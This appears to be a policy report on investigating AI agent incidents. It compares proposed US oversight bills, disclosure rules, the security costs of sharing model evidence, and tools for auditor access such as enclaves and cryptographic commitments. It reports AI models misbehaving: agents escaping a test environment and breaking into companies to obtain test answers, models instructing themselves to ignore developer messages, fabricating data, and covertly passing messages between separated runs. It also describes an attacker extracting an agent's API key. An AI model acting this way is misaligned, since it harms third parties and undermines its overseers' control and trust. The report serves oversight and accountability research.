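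Despite its broad name, the board would review only attacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. Hugging Face is not a federal system, and OpenAI could dispute whether a platform for sharing models is critical infrastructure, much as Transocean disputed whether the Chemical Safety Board could investigate a rig. A death linked to a chatbot would not qualify. The board would also have to coordinate with the Secretary of Commerce, whose department would become the regulator under several other bills.

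AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) lists Senator Mark Warner's bill as introduced on July 21 without co-sponsors. Under the bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), an AI Risk Board would develop tests of dangerous capabilities and best practices for the industry, but would not investigate incidents. Some of its members would come from AI companies. NIST would run a public database and identify the causes of each incident from information volunteered by companies, researchers and others. Oddly, the bill would also require developers to give the National Security Agency access to each frontier model, including its weights, 21 days before release, so the government would get the most sensitive evidence before anything had gone wrong but depend on voluntary submissions for the logs afterwards.

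Other bills would strengthen the evidence without creating a board. The AI Kill Switch Act would require incident reports and the preservation of forensic records, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Hashim and colleagues describe three broader bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. One is a revised FRONTIER Act, which no longer overrides stronger state laws and has not yet regained its Republican co-author. Another, the draft SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators could be very useful after an accident because they would already know the systems, but they might have to explain what they had overlooked.

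| Proposal | Who would handle an incident | What they could obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Markey's bill | Independent board | Testimony by subpoena |
| Arnold and Llerena | Federal investigative body | Documents and testimony by compulsion |
| Warner's bill | NIST, through a database | Voluntary reports |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Federal government | Mandatory reports, with forensic records preserved |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Regulator with evaluators inside companies | Direct testing of models before deployment |
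| 2024 hub proposal | Probably NIST | Voluntary reports |

An AI board would need the power to rerun the exact model with one thing changed, which none of these proposals clearly offers. Investigators can learn from testimony and documents why a team ignored an alert, but they usually need such reruns to find out why an agent attacked somebody. A statute should grant that power explicitly.

The politics are uncertain. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new Democratic majorities should help Markey, who will have to reintroduce his bill in January. A board also has some appeal to both parties. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described one such proposal in November.

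### Who should see the findings

Clem Delangue of Hugging Face asked for the fullest release. After meeting OpenAI executives, he called for "radical transparency" in a July 25 post on X, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He wanted OpenAI to release the agents' traces "so the entire research community can study what happened", quoted in The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. He also asked for $100 million of computing power to build cyber defences.

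The German wiki is good evidence for his view. Outside researchers reconstructed the agents' deleted posts from the site's edit history and published them before OpenAI disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). They could do this only because the agents had posted on a public website. Full traces would let many more people look for what the company and its chosen investigators missed.

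But Delangue can consent only to the release of Hugging Face's own data. Once someone removes other people's secrets and the usable attacks from the traces, the public gets a redacted record.

Redaction is acceptable if someone other than the company does it, because readers cannot tell whether a company removed a detail for being dangerous or for being embarrassing. A board could keep the complete version, publish the factual record alongside its report as the NTSB does, and give a reason for each type of omission. Warner's bill would require NIST to consult the developer before publishing information about a safety incident. This is a reasonable way to catch trade secrets, provided the developer cannot block the publication of anything else.

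The most restrictive option is to share findings only among authorities and developers. Reports under the EU's Code of Practice go to the AI Office and national authorities, not to the public, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The Moran bill would have the Commerce Department share reports with intelligence and law enforcement agencies, according to the Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*. Confidential sharing is quick and lets companies include technical detail, but victims and independent researchers receive nothing, and outsiders can't see whether the authorities acted.

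Wei and Heim distinguish security weaknesses, which attackers can exploit once they know about them, from safety hazards, which others need to know about to learn from them. The July break-in involved both. Details of the route out of the test environment should have gone immediately to other developers with similar environments, and to the public only after those developers had fixed the weakness. The finding that agents would attack a real company to get test answers gave attackers little help, so there was no good reason to keep it confidential.

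### OpenAI's voluntary reports

After the wiki episode, OpenAI said it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. On September 16, 2026, the company disclosed six more incidents and announced a procedure for future ones.

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the incidents. OpenAI found 27 working summaries in which an unreleased model had written itself instructions to ignore its developer's messages. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to hide mistakes and invent missing data. A model searched public code for leaked access keys, failed to get the data it was looking for, and fabricated earnings figures. In other cases, models uploaded files to public hosting services or used an internal software repository to pass messages between training runs that OpenAI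 had meant to keep separate.

SB 53 probably would not have required reporting any of these incidents, so the scheme covers much more than the law does. But the public did not hear about the earliest incident, which happened in October 2025, until about eleven months later.

Under the new procedure, any employee can flag a suspected case, and OpenAI's safety and alignment teams assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations take longer and have no fixed deadline. OpenAI may issue an early notice while it investigates, and may delay releasing details for legal or security reasons. Employees who disagree with a decision not to disclose an incident can appeal to senior leadership.

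The open-ended track is generally for complex cases involving third parties. A break-in at another company would therefore have no firm deadline, even though the victim has the most urgent need to know. Johnson reports such a case from just before the scheme began. OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Australia's social services agency in June, and the company learned of it in August. According to the Australian prime minister, OpenAI notified the government only on September 10, by emailing a general inbox.

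OpenAI also decides which track applies, writes the description and keeps the transcripts. A conditional disclosure duty could adopt the scheme's broad coverage and its right for any employee to raise a case, but also let employees who are overruled appeal to an authority outside the company. It should also set the shortest deadline, rather than the longest, for telling an organisation that an agent has broken into its systems.

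## Estimating the security and privacy costs of disclosure

Companies often object to disclosure because the evidence could leak. This objection is stronger when a leak is more likely, would do more harm, or would be harder to remedy. Stolen model weights could help attackers around the world, while a leaked record of when staff saw an alert would mostly embarrass the company.

### Ranking the evidence by danger

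Nobody has measured these harms on a common scale, so any ranking is partly a judgement. The ranking below assumes the evidence concerns a frontier model whose weights are not public, and it puts harm to the public above harm to the company.

| Evidence | What could happen | Can the harm be undone? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Thieves run the model without safeguards | No, though the copy matters less once similar models are public |
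| Weapons information in logs | Somebody uses it to build a weapon | No |
| Training methods | A rival company or state builds better models | No, though a method loses its value once others discover it |
| Working exploits and live passwords in logs | Criminals break into other people's systems | Mostly, if the owners fix the flaws and change the passwords in time |
| Users' conversations | Blackmail, fraud or embarrassment | Rarely; a user can change a password but not a medical history |
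| Business secrets, such as release dates | Competitors gain at the company's expense | Partly, through compensation |
| Names of staff who raised concerns | Retaliation, and fewer concerns raised in future | Partly; compensation may not persuade colleagues to speak up |

Model weights come first because a thief can use them immediately. The research organisation RAND wrote in a 2024 report on securing weights that theft would give an attacker a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". The danger from theft declines as other models catch up. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, whose weights anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier. In 2025 the institute had found gaps of six to ten months. It warns that this does not predict whether open models will match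 more recent jumps in hacking ability, such as that of Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

Training methods are harder to contain than model weights because some are simple enough to explain in a short conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a stolen method can be more valuable than any single model because it can improve every later model the thief trains. But the thief also needs computing power, data and good engineers. The paper adds that experts disagree about whether society gains or loses when general improvements spread. A company's loss from a leaked method is therefore a poor estimate of the public's loss, since part of the company's loss is a competitor's gain.

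Most pages of a log are harmless, but a few may be very dangerous. The chain of thought also has commercial value, because a competitor can train a cheaper model on a stronger model's outputs, a technique called distillation. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw in an OpenAI system that let researchers move reasoning traces between models, which could make distillation cheaper. A competitor would probably learn little from the transcripts of one incident, but might learn a lot from millions of them.

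Disclosure can cause some of these harms without a leak. A user loses some privacy as soon as a stranger reads the conversation. Employees may also keep quiet about their concerns if a state can demand their names, as Alabama did. The subpoena from the Alabama Attorney General's Office defines identifying a person to include giving a home or business address, a telephone number and an email address. Encryption would not remove that deterrent, and nobody has measured how strong it is.

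### Attacks on the people who receive evidence

METR, the research group OpenAI brought in to investigate the July break-in, had itself been attacked twice earlier in the year. It published an account of both incidents in August 2026.

In March, a METR researcher was running agents on a personal cloud server that was supposed to require a login. The app, written with AI, had a flaw that silently turned the login off, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and asked an agent to reveal its API key, the credential that let it use a company's models. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to consume about $600,000 worth of model credits. The company had given METR the credits for free, and the key had no spending limit. METR's staff were also used to heavy usage and strange error messages, so they did not notice for some time.

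In early May, METR received a warning that hackers were targeting it. They appeared to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. They used AI agents to search for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and attempted to trick staff into revealing their own. During the same period, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer made it possible to read unpublished test data. The database holding this data should have covered only less sensitive models, but it accidentally included some outputs from sensitive ones. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. The attackers had probed the same part of the system, but METR believes they did not find the bug or read anything private.

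METR sorts both data and credentials into four categories of sensitivity, from published data to companies' training methods. The stolen key was in the second category because it gave access only to public models. The outputs exposed in May were in the third, which also includes keys for private models and for models without their usual safeguards. As far as METR knows, neither incident exposed anything in the fourth, which also covers release dates and companies' internal incidents.

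METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public services from its internal systems, and required a security review before researchers put an app online. It also made its credentials expire sooner, expanded its logging, and set alerts for unusual spending. These changes are sensible, but METR was handling confidential material before it made them. It may look less secure than other recipients only because it published its mistakes.

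The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged that even amateurs could exploit exposed credentials and badly configured systems. An estimate of the risk from disclosure should therefore include the chance that somebody puts a sensitive file in the wrong place.

Courts have had more serious breaches. Bloomberg News' *Russian Hackers Lurked in US Courts for Years, Took Sealed Files* (2025) reports that hackers used stolen credentials and a flaw in an outdated server to enter the federal courts' records system, where they searched specifically for sealed documents. In September 2025, more than 20 federal courts stopped letting anyone view sealed documents electronically, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Restricts Access to Sealed Records After Cyber Hack* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *US Courts Speed Up Plans for New Case System After Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports that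 the judiciary then brought forward its new filing system by two to three years. In April 2026, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Western District of Michigan (2026) issued new rules for sealed documents because of a "recent escalation of cyberattacks".

The European Commission, which can demand evidence under the AI Act, detected an attack on its own systems on October 22, 2026. Martin's *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (2026) reports that the attackers used a publicly available AI tool and that the Commission took several services offline. ABC News' *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack* (2026) reports that the attackers took names and email addresses, among other data, from a training website. This data is much less sensitive than a model's transcripts, but the Commission was still investigating the extent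 of the leak in late November.

Law firms hold much of the evidence that companies produce in lawsuits. Breaches at Baker McKenzie and Troutman affected nearly 90,000 people, according to eSecurity Planet's *Baker McKenzie, Troutman* (2026). Attackers got into both firms by deceiving people. Quinn Emanuel and McDermott also had breaches, and Law360's *Quinn Emanuel, McDermott Hit By Data Breaches* (2026) reports dozens of incidents at US law firms in 2026.

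These cases show that attackers target investigators, courts and lawyers. They do not show how likely a particular recipient is to lose a particular file, because nobody has counted the sensitive files that stayed safe. No one has reported that any of these attackers took model weights.

### How secure the weights already are

Disclosing a copy of a model's weights adds to the existing risk at the company. RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels for model weights by the attackers each level should stop. The table gives rough upper limits on those attackers' resources for one operation.

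| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in a standard operation | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

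*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary from mid-2026, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. If that is right, they are exposed to operations that the most capable states can carry out more than 100 times a year. It also lists several lapses at Anthropic that spring. In April, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected users. The company also accidentally exposed source code for its programming tool, Claude Code.

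Protection against the strongest attackers is still being worked out. The first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which covers the highest security level, appeared only in May.

The weights of a company at SL3 are already at some risk of theft before an investigator arrives. But if the company gives a copy to an agency at SL2, thieves can attack the agency instead. Even SL2 requires weights to stay on servers and off local devices such as laptops, so the discs and portable drives that Alabama specified for its evidence would be unsuitable.

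### A worked estimate

Suppose an investigator can either take a copy of a model's weights or study the model under supervision at the company. Taking the copy makes sense only if:

added investigative value > added probability of a leak × loss from a leak

The following figures are illustrative. If a leak would cost $10 billion and giving investigators a copy raises its probability by 0.5 percentage points, the expected cost is 0.005 × $10 billion, or $50 million. To justify this risk, the copy must be worth at least $50 million more to the investigation than supervised access.

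| Situation | Loss from a leak | Added probability | Value the copy must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $10 billion | 0.5 points | $50 million |
| Very secure recipient | $10 billion | 0.1 points | $10 million |
| Poorly secured recipient | $10 billion | 2 points | $200 million |
| Older model, nearly matched by public ones | $1 billion | 0.5 points | $5 million |
| Model with unmatched hacking ability | $100 billion | 0.5 points | $500 million |
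| Redacted transcripts instead of weights | $5 million | 2 points | $100,000 |

The last row shows why investigators should usually be able to take copies of transcripts. If a copy saves a team of experts a few weeks of travelling to the company, it could easily be worth $100,000.

Whether taking a copy of the weights is justified depends mostly on how good the supervised access is. Suppose a repeat of the incident would cost $2 billion. In the starting case, the copy would have to raise the chance of preventing that repeat by 2.5 percentage points to be worth taking. If investigators can already rerun the exact model and edit its transcripts at the company, a copy might add only 0.1 points, worth $2 million, which is too little to justify taking it in any of the five cases. But if the company allows only a guided tour and a few prepared demonstrations, a copy might raise the chance of prevention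 from 10% to 40%. That would be worth $600 million, enough to justify taking it in all five cases. Even then, an authority that can demand better supervised access should do that first, since it could get most of the benefit without the extra copy.

The estimate can go badly wrong if the company makes it alone. The company would bear much of the commercial loss from a leak, while other people would bear much of the harm from a repeated failure, so it has a reason to exaggerate the loss and ignore the harm. An authority is tempted to do the opposite, because it gets the credit for a successful investigation and may not bear the losses from a leak.

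Expected cost is a poor guide to very large and permanent losses. A 0.5% chance of losing $10 billion has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $50 million, but most people would choose the certain loss if the alternative could help somebody carry out a devastating attack. For the most dangerous models, a decision-maker could reasonably require the copy's benefit to be several times its expected cost.

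Privacy costs depend more than security costs do on how many people the request covers. Suppose an investigator takes 20 million conversations, that 1% of them would identify and harm a user if they leaked, and that the harm averages $1,000 per user. A leak would cost $200 million, so an added risk of one percentage point has an expected cost of $2 million. Under the same assumptions, a request for 500 conversations has an expected cost of $50. Narrowing the request would protect users far more than improving the recipient's security. The calculation leaves out the intrusion of having investigators read the conversations, which is certain and also grows with the size of the request.

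### The case that companies overstate secrecy

Companies have reasons to describe embarrassing evidence as dangerous. Megan Garcia has said that Character.AI called some of her dead son's last messages trade secrets. A judge told OpenAI to redact less of the chat logs it gave to the newspapers suing it. Much of what an incident investigator needs, such as alert times and test settings, would be of little use to an attacker once the company had fixed the problem.

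Other supposed secrets are already spreading. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to US agencies, six AI firms based in China extracted capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on a large scale. The firms did not need material held by investigators to do this, which is a reason to doubt broad claims of secrecy. But their efforts also show that competitors badly want the information, so they do not justify publishing everything.

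Secrecy also carries risks, because other companies cannot look for a failure they have not heard of. Nine days after OpenAI disclosed the July break-in, Anthropic reported that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. METR also did an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no agents that had hacked outsiders. The timing suggests that one company's disclosure can prompt others to check, although they might have done so anyway.

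This argument is strong for disclosing facts about how an incident happened but weak for disclosing model weights, because other developers can learn that an agent escaped through a badly configured network without receiving the model.

### Testing a claim of secrecy

An authority should not accept a claim that a whole file is secret. Alabama's subpoena requires OpenAI to list each document or passage it withholds as legally privileged, with its date, type, author, recipients and the reason for withholding it. The same format would work for trade secrets and dangerous content.

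For each item, the company could then answer questions based on the traits that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use to describe how vulnerable a training method is:

- Can outsiders already see it, or infer it from how the model behaves?
- How many employees, former employees and contractors know it?
- What else would a thief need in order to use it?
- How long will it stay valuable?

The authority should also ask whether the company can remove the sensitive part and leave what the investigators need.

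Suppose a company refuses to hand over any records of a test in which an agent broke into a hospital's computers, saying the records contain trade secrets and dangerous material. Reviewing the records item by item would give a more useful answer than a blanket refusal.

| Item | What to check | Reasonable result |
|---|---|---|
| Times and addresses of the agent's connections | Does the hospital have them in its own logs? | Disclose |
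| The agent's written reasoning | Is there enough of it to help train a competitor's model? | Disclose for the affected runs, in confidence |
| A working exploit | Has the software's maker issued a fix, and have users installed it? | Name the flaw now; until users are safe, show the code only under supervision |
| Hospital passwords | Does anyone need the passwords themselves? | Black them out and identify the accounts |
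| Reward settings from training | Have other developers published similar ones? | Disclose if so; otherwise inspect them at the company |
| Names of engineers who raised concerns | Do investigators need to interview them? | Give job titles first |

An engineer at the company should sign the answers, and an independent expert should check a sample of them. If the expert finds that the company has called harmless material dangerous, the authority could make it pay for a review of everything it withheld. A suitable expert may be hard to find, because the people who best know whether a training method is already common often work for competitors. A former employee of another developer might be suitable, if the company can object to a particular person but not to having a reviewer.

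Checking each item separately can miss a secret that harmless items reveal only in combination. For example, a model's speed, the number of chips it runs on and its memory use might together reveal a confidential design. The company should be able to object to disclosure on this ground, but it should have to name the items and explain to the reviewer what they reveal together. The authority could then withhold one of them and disclose the rest.

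## Giving investigators access without giving them copies

Investigators can often study a model or a set of records while it stays on the company's computers or with a custodian both sides trust. Shevlane (2022) proposed this approach, called structured access, as a way to release AI models to the public safely, rather than as a tool for investigators. Shevlane's starting point was that a model is both a file and a tool. Once a developer hands over the file, it can't take it back or stop the recipient from passing it on, but if it lets people use the model through an online service instead, it can limit what they do with the model and withdraw access later.

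Handing over part of a file is a poor compromise. Microsoft researchers released the chatbot DialoGPT without the code that generates its text because its answers could be offensive. The release was unusable without substitute code, but users who found some had the complete chatbot.

In Shevlane's scheme, the developer usually decides what users may do and can monitor them. That makes sense for customers, but investigators are there to check the developer, so somebody else has to decide what they may do. Shevlane accepted that governments could regulate these decisions or that developers could delegate them.

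### Six forms of access

Suppose again that an agent under test has broken into a hospital's computers. The most limited useful access is a supervised account on the model's programming interface (API). Investigators send prompts and receive answers, while the weights stay on the company's servers. They can build a simulated hospital and count how often the model attacks it. But the company could set a low limit on queries or secretly substitute a safer version of the model. It can also read every prompt, so its lawyers would see what the investigators suspect.

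A better account shows the chain of thought and turns off the filters that protect the public product. Investigators can then tell whether the model refused to attack, failed to, or was blocked by a filter. The weights are still safe from copying, though anyone who stole the account's password could use the unfiltered model for real attacks. A company could weaken this access by providing only summaries of the reasoning, or by replacing the model involved in the incident with a version trained never to refuse.

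Investigators can examine logs remotely through an account on the company's servers that lets them search and count entries but not download them. They might find warnings from weeks earlier that nobody had thought to mention. Because they can't download transcripts, they can't lose a drive full of them, although a determined investigator could still photograph the screen. The company could obstruct the work by loading only some of the logs or, almost as effectively, by providing a very slow search tool.

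Investigators who work on the company's machines at its offices can study the model more deeply, including its internals, and question engineers about what they find. If the machines have no outside connection, a remote attacker can't use a stolen login. But working on site doesn't guarantee much access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the outside researchers who worked at OpenAI after the July break-in could not query the internal model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. Locking away a dangerous model is a sensible precaution, but it also prevents investigators from rerunning it. The researchers also had to ask OpenAI for data because they could not retrieve it themselves.

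A neutral custodian, such as a national laboratory, could hold the evidence in a secure facility and let investigators work there. This would keep the company from watching them or altering the evidence, but it would also create a second place where the model could be stolen. The company could also technically comply by delivering the weights without the software needed to run them or the tools the agent had used.

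The last form of access is to give investigators a copy, so they can repeat or extend their tests without relying on the company or asking anyone's permission. This does not reduce the security risk. The earlier estimates suggest that transferring a copy is often reasonable for redacted transcripts but rarely for weights. A company that wanted to obstruct the investigation could send an incomplete copy or fight the transfer in court for months.

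### How deep the access needs to be

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who see only a model's inputs and outputs will miss serious faults. A model has too many possible inputs to test them all, and outputs alone don't show whether a refusal came from the model or a filter.

Casper and colleagues' main remedy is "de facto white-box" access, which doesn't require copying the weights. Auditors send a procedure to the company's servers, which run it on the real model and return the result. Auditors could first write and test the procedure on a mock model that contains no secrets. They warn that it can be hard to tell which requests are dangerous. A small sample of the weights probably reveals little, but some innocent-looking products of weights and internal signals could allow someone to reconstruct the model.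 Casper and colleagues therefore want a process for settling a developer's objections to particular requests.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for starting with black-box access. It calls this the minimum needed for an informative audit, because the results reflect the system's actual behavior, and notes that it carries fewer risks than deeper access. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since both treat outputs as necessary for an audit.

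The case for starting with shallow access is stronger for incidents than for audits. An auditor is looking for unknown faults, but an investigator already has at least one input that produced a failure and can make small changes to it. Backdoors are an exception, because the input that triggers one may be missing from the records. Shallow access is enough only if investigators get the exact model and settings from the incident.

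Outside evaluators have often had less access than this. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluators often get only black-box access, sometimes with chains of thought, along with information they can't verify. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, while the EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In one case, METR had to settle for OpenAI's statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

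Government institutes have sometimes gained better access. Anthropic and OpenAI reported in October 2025 on their work with the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that the developers had provided deep access to their systems. CEPA, a think tank, reports that the UK institute was the only non-American body allowed to judge the safety of Claude Mythos, and that it published an evaluation within a week.

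These arrangements show that companies can give outsiders deep access when they want to. But the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the work with both companies as "ongoing voluntary collaborations", so either company could presumably withdraw after an embarrassing finding.

### Secure hardware

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that encrypts the data it is working on, so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign a statement of exactly which software is running. This signed statement, called an attestation, lets two parties who distrust each other share a computer:

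1. The company and the investigators agree on an analysis, such as counting the transcripts in which an agent recognised that a hospital was real, and on who receives the result.
2. One side starts an enclave, usually on a rented cloud server.
3. Each side checks the attestation against the software it expected.
4. The company uploads the model or transcripts and the investigators upload their tests, all encrypted so that only the enclave can open them.
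5. Both sides approve. The enclave runs the analysis, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced on August 27 that Google had let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its lighter models, in this way. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used unreleased questions from the industry consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own. OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the questions or the answers.

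This was a big step up from a trial OpenMined ran in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Falcon, Wagh and colleagues, describes that trial, which used the small public model GPT-2 and five rows of test data.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Google pilot ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Spreading a larger model over many protected chips is still future work. The paper puts the computing overhead below 5%, but that figure comes from a 2023 Nvidia article, not from the pilot. Legal agreements and code review delayed the pilot more than the hardware did.

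The pilot also required AVERI to trust Google more than an investigator should trust a company under investigation. Some of Google's code stayed secret, so AVERI could not rule out that it would leak the questions. Google also owned the cloud servers, and its services signed and verified the attestation. In a real investigation, a different cloud provider should host the enclave, and someone independent of the company should verify the attestation.

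Unlike an ordinary API account, an enclave would still prevent the company from reading investigators' questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect evaluators' secrets particularly badly. But an enclave releases only what both sides agreed on beforehand, so investigators who don't yet know what they are looking for need to read some transcripts first.

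The cost rises steeply without suitable chips. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a small Llama model in an enclave on ordinary processors.

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Speed, tokens per second | Accuracy on a knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed model in an enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Compressed model, similar processor, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
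| Uncompressed model on a graphics chip, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave itself roughly doubled the running time, but most of the slowdown came from the lack of a graphics chip. The loss of accuracy is a bigger problem for investigators. The model had to be compressed to fit into memory, so they would not be examining the exact model that caused the incident.

### Proving which model or log was examined

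An attestation is little help if the company loads the wrong model. The company can guard against this suspicion with a cryptographic commitment, made before anyone knows that there will be an investigation. It joins the model file *m* to a long random number *r* and publishes the hash:

c = Hash(m ‖ r)

Nobody can work out the model from *c*, and the company can't later find a different model that produces the same *c*. Schnabl and colleagues go further and link the hashes of the model, the test and the result in one signed record. After a crash, for example, the operator of a self-driving car could show a court that the model driving it was the one that had passed an audit.

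Commitments also work for logs. The company hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on until one hash remains, which it deposits with an outside body. To prove later that a transcript was among a million entries, the company needs to reveal only that transcript and 20 hashes, because 2^20 is about a million.

It is harder to prove that a committed model produced a particular answer, but a zero-knowledge proof can do this without revealing the weights. *NanoZK* (2026) builds one from a separate proof for each layer, and the proofs total about 83 kilobytes for 12 layers. Large models have many more layers, and producing such proofs has generally been slow.

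Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, reduce the cost by asking for proofs of only a few answers, chosen at random. Suppose a provider secretly uses a cheaper model for 10% of queries, and each check of a substituted answer has just a 1% chance of exposing it. To catch the provider with 95% probability, an auditor needs

N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.10 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000 checks.

This is a tiny number for a service that answers billions of queries, and Guo and colleagues measured about 1% overhead. But they assume that the provider cheats to save money and does so on at least a tenth of its queries. A company hiding evidence might substitute a different model on one query in a thousand, and by the same formula an auditor would then need about 300,000 checks. Investigators should therefore ask for a proof or an attestation for every rerun they plan to rely on.

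### Removing identities from user data

Investigators will sometimes have to read what users wrote. The company, or preferably a custodian, can first replace names, addresses and account numbers with codes. The codes should be consistent, so that "User 12" is the same person in every conversation. The custodian should keep the key in case somebody needs a warning.

Replacing users' names with codes is weak privacy protection by itself. In 2006 AOL published the searches of about 650,000 people under code numbers, and reporters soon identified one of them, Thelma Arnold, from her searches. OpenAI raised the same problem about chats in the Times case. Because of this risk, investigators should read coded chats only under controlled access.

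When investigators only need to know how common a problem is, they can ask for totals. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes systems that protect each person's data until the system has combined it into a sum. Totals can still give someone away, for instance if two of them differ by a single user. Differential privacy deals with this by adding random noise. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set of results S, it guarantees that

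P(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in S).

A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. At ε = 0.1, one person's data can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. If each user counts once, the standard method changes a count by 10 on average. An error of that size hardly matters in a count of 5,000 users who received dangerous medical advice, but it makes a count of three useless.

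### Source-code rooms and researcher access in Europe

Courts have long run inspection rooms for source code. The federal court for Northern California publishes a model order for patent cases that keeps the code on a secured computer in a room with no internet connection. Reviewers may search the code and request limited printed excerpts. The owner may watch the reviewers, but only to prevent copying. Each side must name its experts in advance so that the other can object. People who have seen the secrets may not help write patents in the same field for two years.

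Most of this would suit AI investigations, especially the limit on watching. The room would need more equipment than one for reading code, because people have to run a model to learn much about it.

Investigators may also be unable to confirm that the code they inspect is the code in use, as Britain found with Huawei. From 2010, a centre in Banbury examined the source code of the company's telecoms equipment. In 2018, the centre's oversight board reported that it could not be sure this was the code running in British networks, because Huawei's process for building its software was not reliably repeatable. A cryptographic commitment to each deployed model would prevent much of this problem in AI.

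Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act has a good procedure for deciding who gets access. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply for non-public data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A national regulator checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, can protect the data, and need it to study systemic risks. The regulator then sends the request to the platform, which has 15 days to ask for changes. The platform can ask only if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, and it must suggest another way to meet the request.

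An AI law could copy the short list of objections and the duty to suggest an alternative. Vetting can take months, which is too slow after an incident, so an authority would have to clear its investigators in advance. The law would also need penalties. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, which is a separate right under the same article.

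### A model access protocol

The authority keeps a list of investigators it has already cleared by checking their background and finances. When an incident occurs, it gives the company the names of the team. The company then has two working days to object to anyone with a specific conflict of interest, such as current work for a competitor. The rest of the team starts in the meantime. Anyone who sees training methods may not work on a competing model for a year. This ban will put off some good candidates, so it shouldn't apply to people who read only transcripts.

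Investigators may bring their own analysis code and an AI model to help them read the logs. The model should come from another developer, because the company's own models may share the fault under investigation, and its weights should be public so that it can run without an outside connection. An independent engineer checks the tools for malware, and the company may not read them. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically and give each person access only to what their role requires, with a record of every file opened. The authority should keep that record, because the company could use it to learn what the investigators were interested in. The protocol should also set a minimum query speed.

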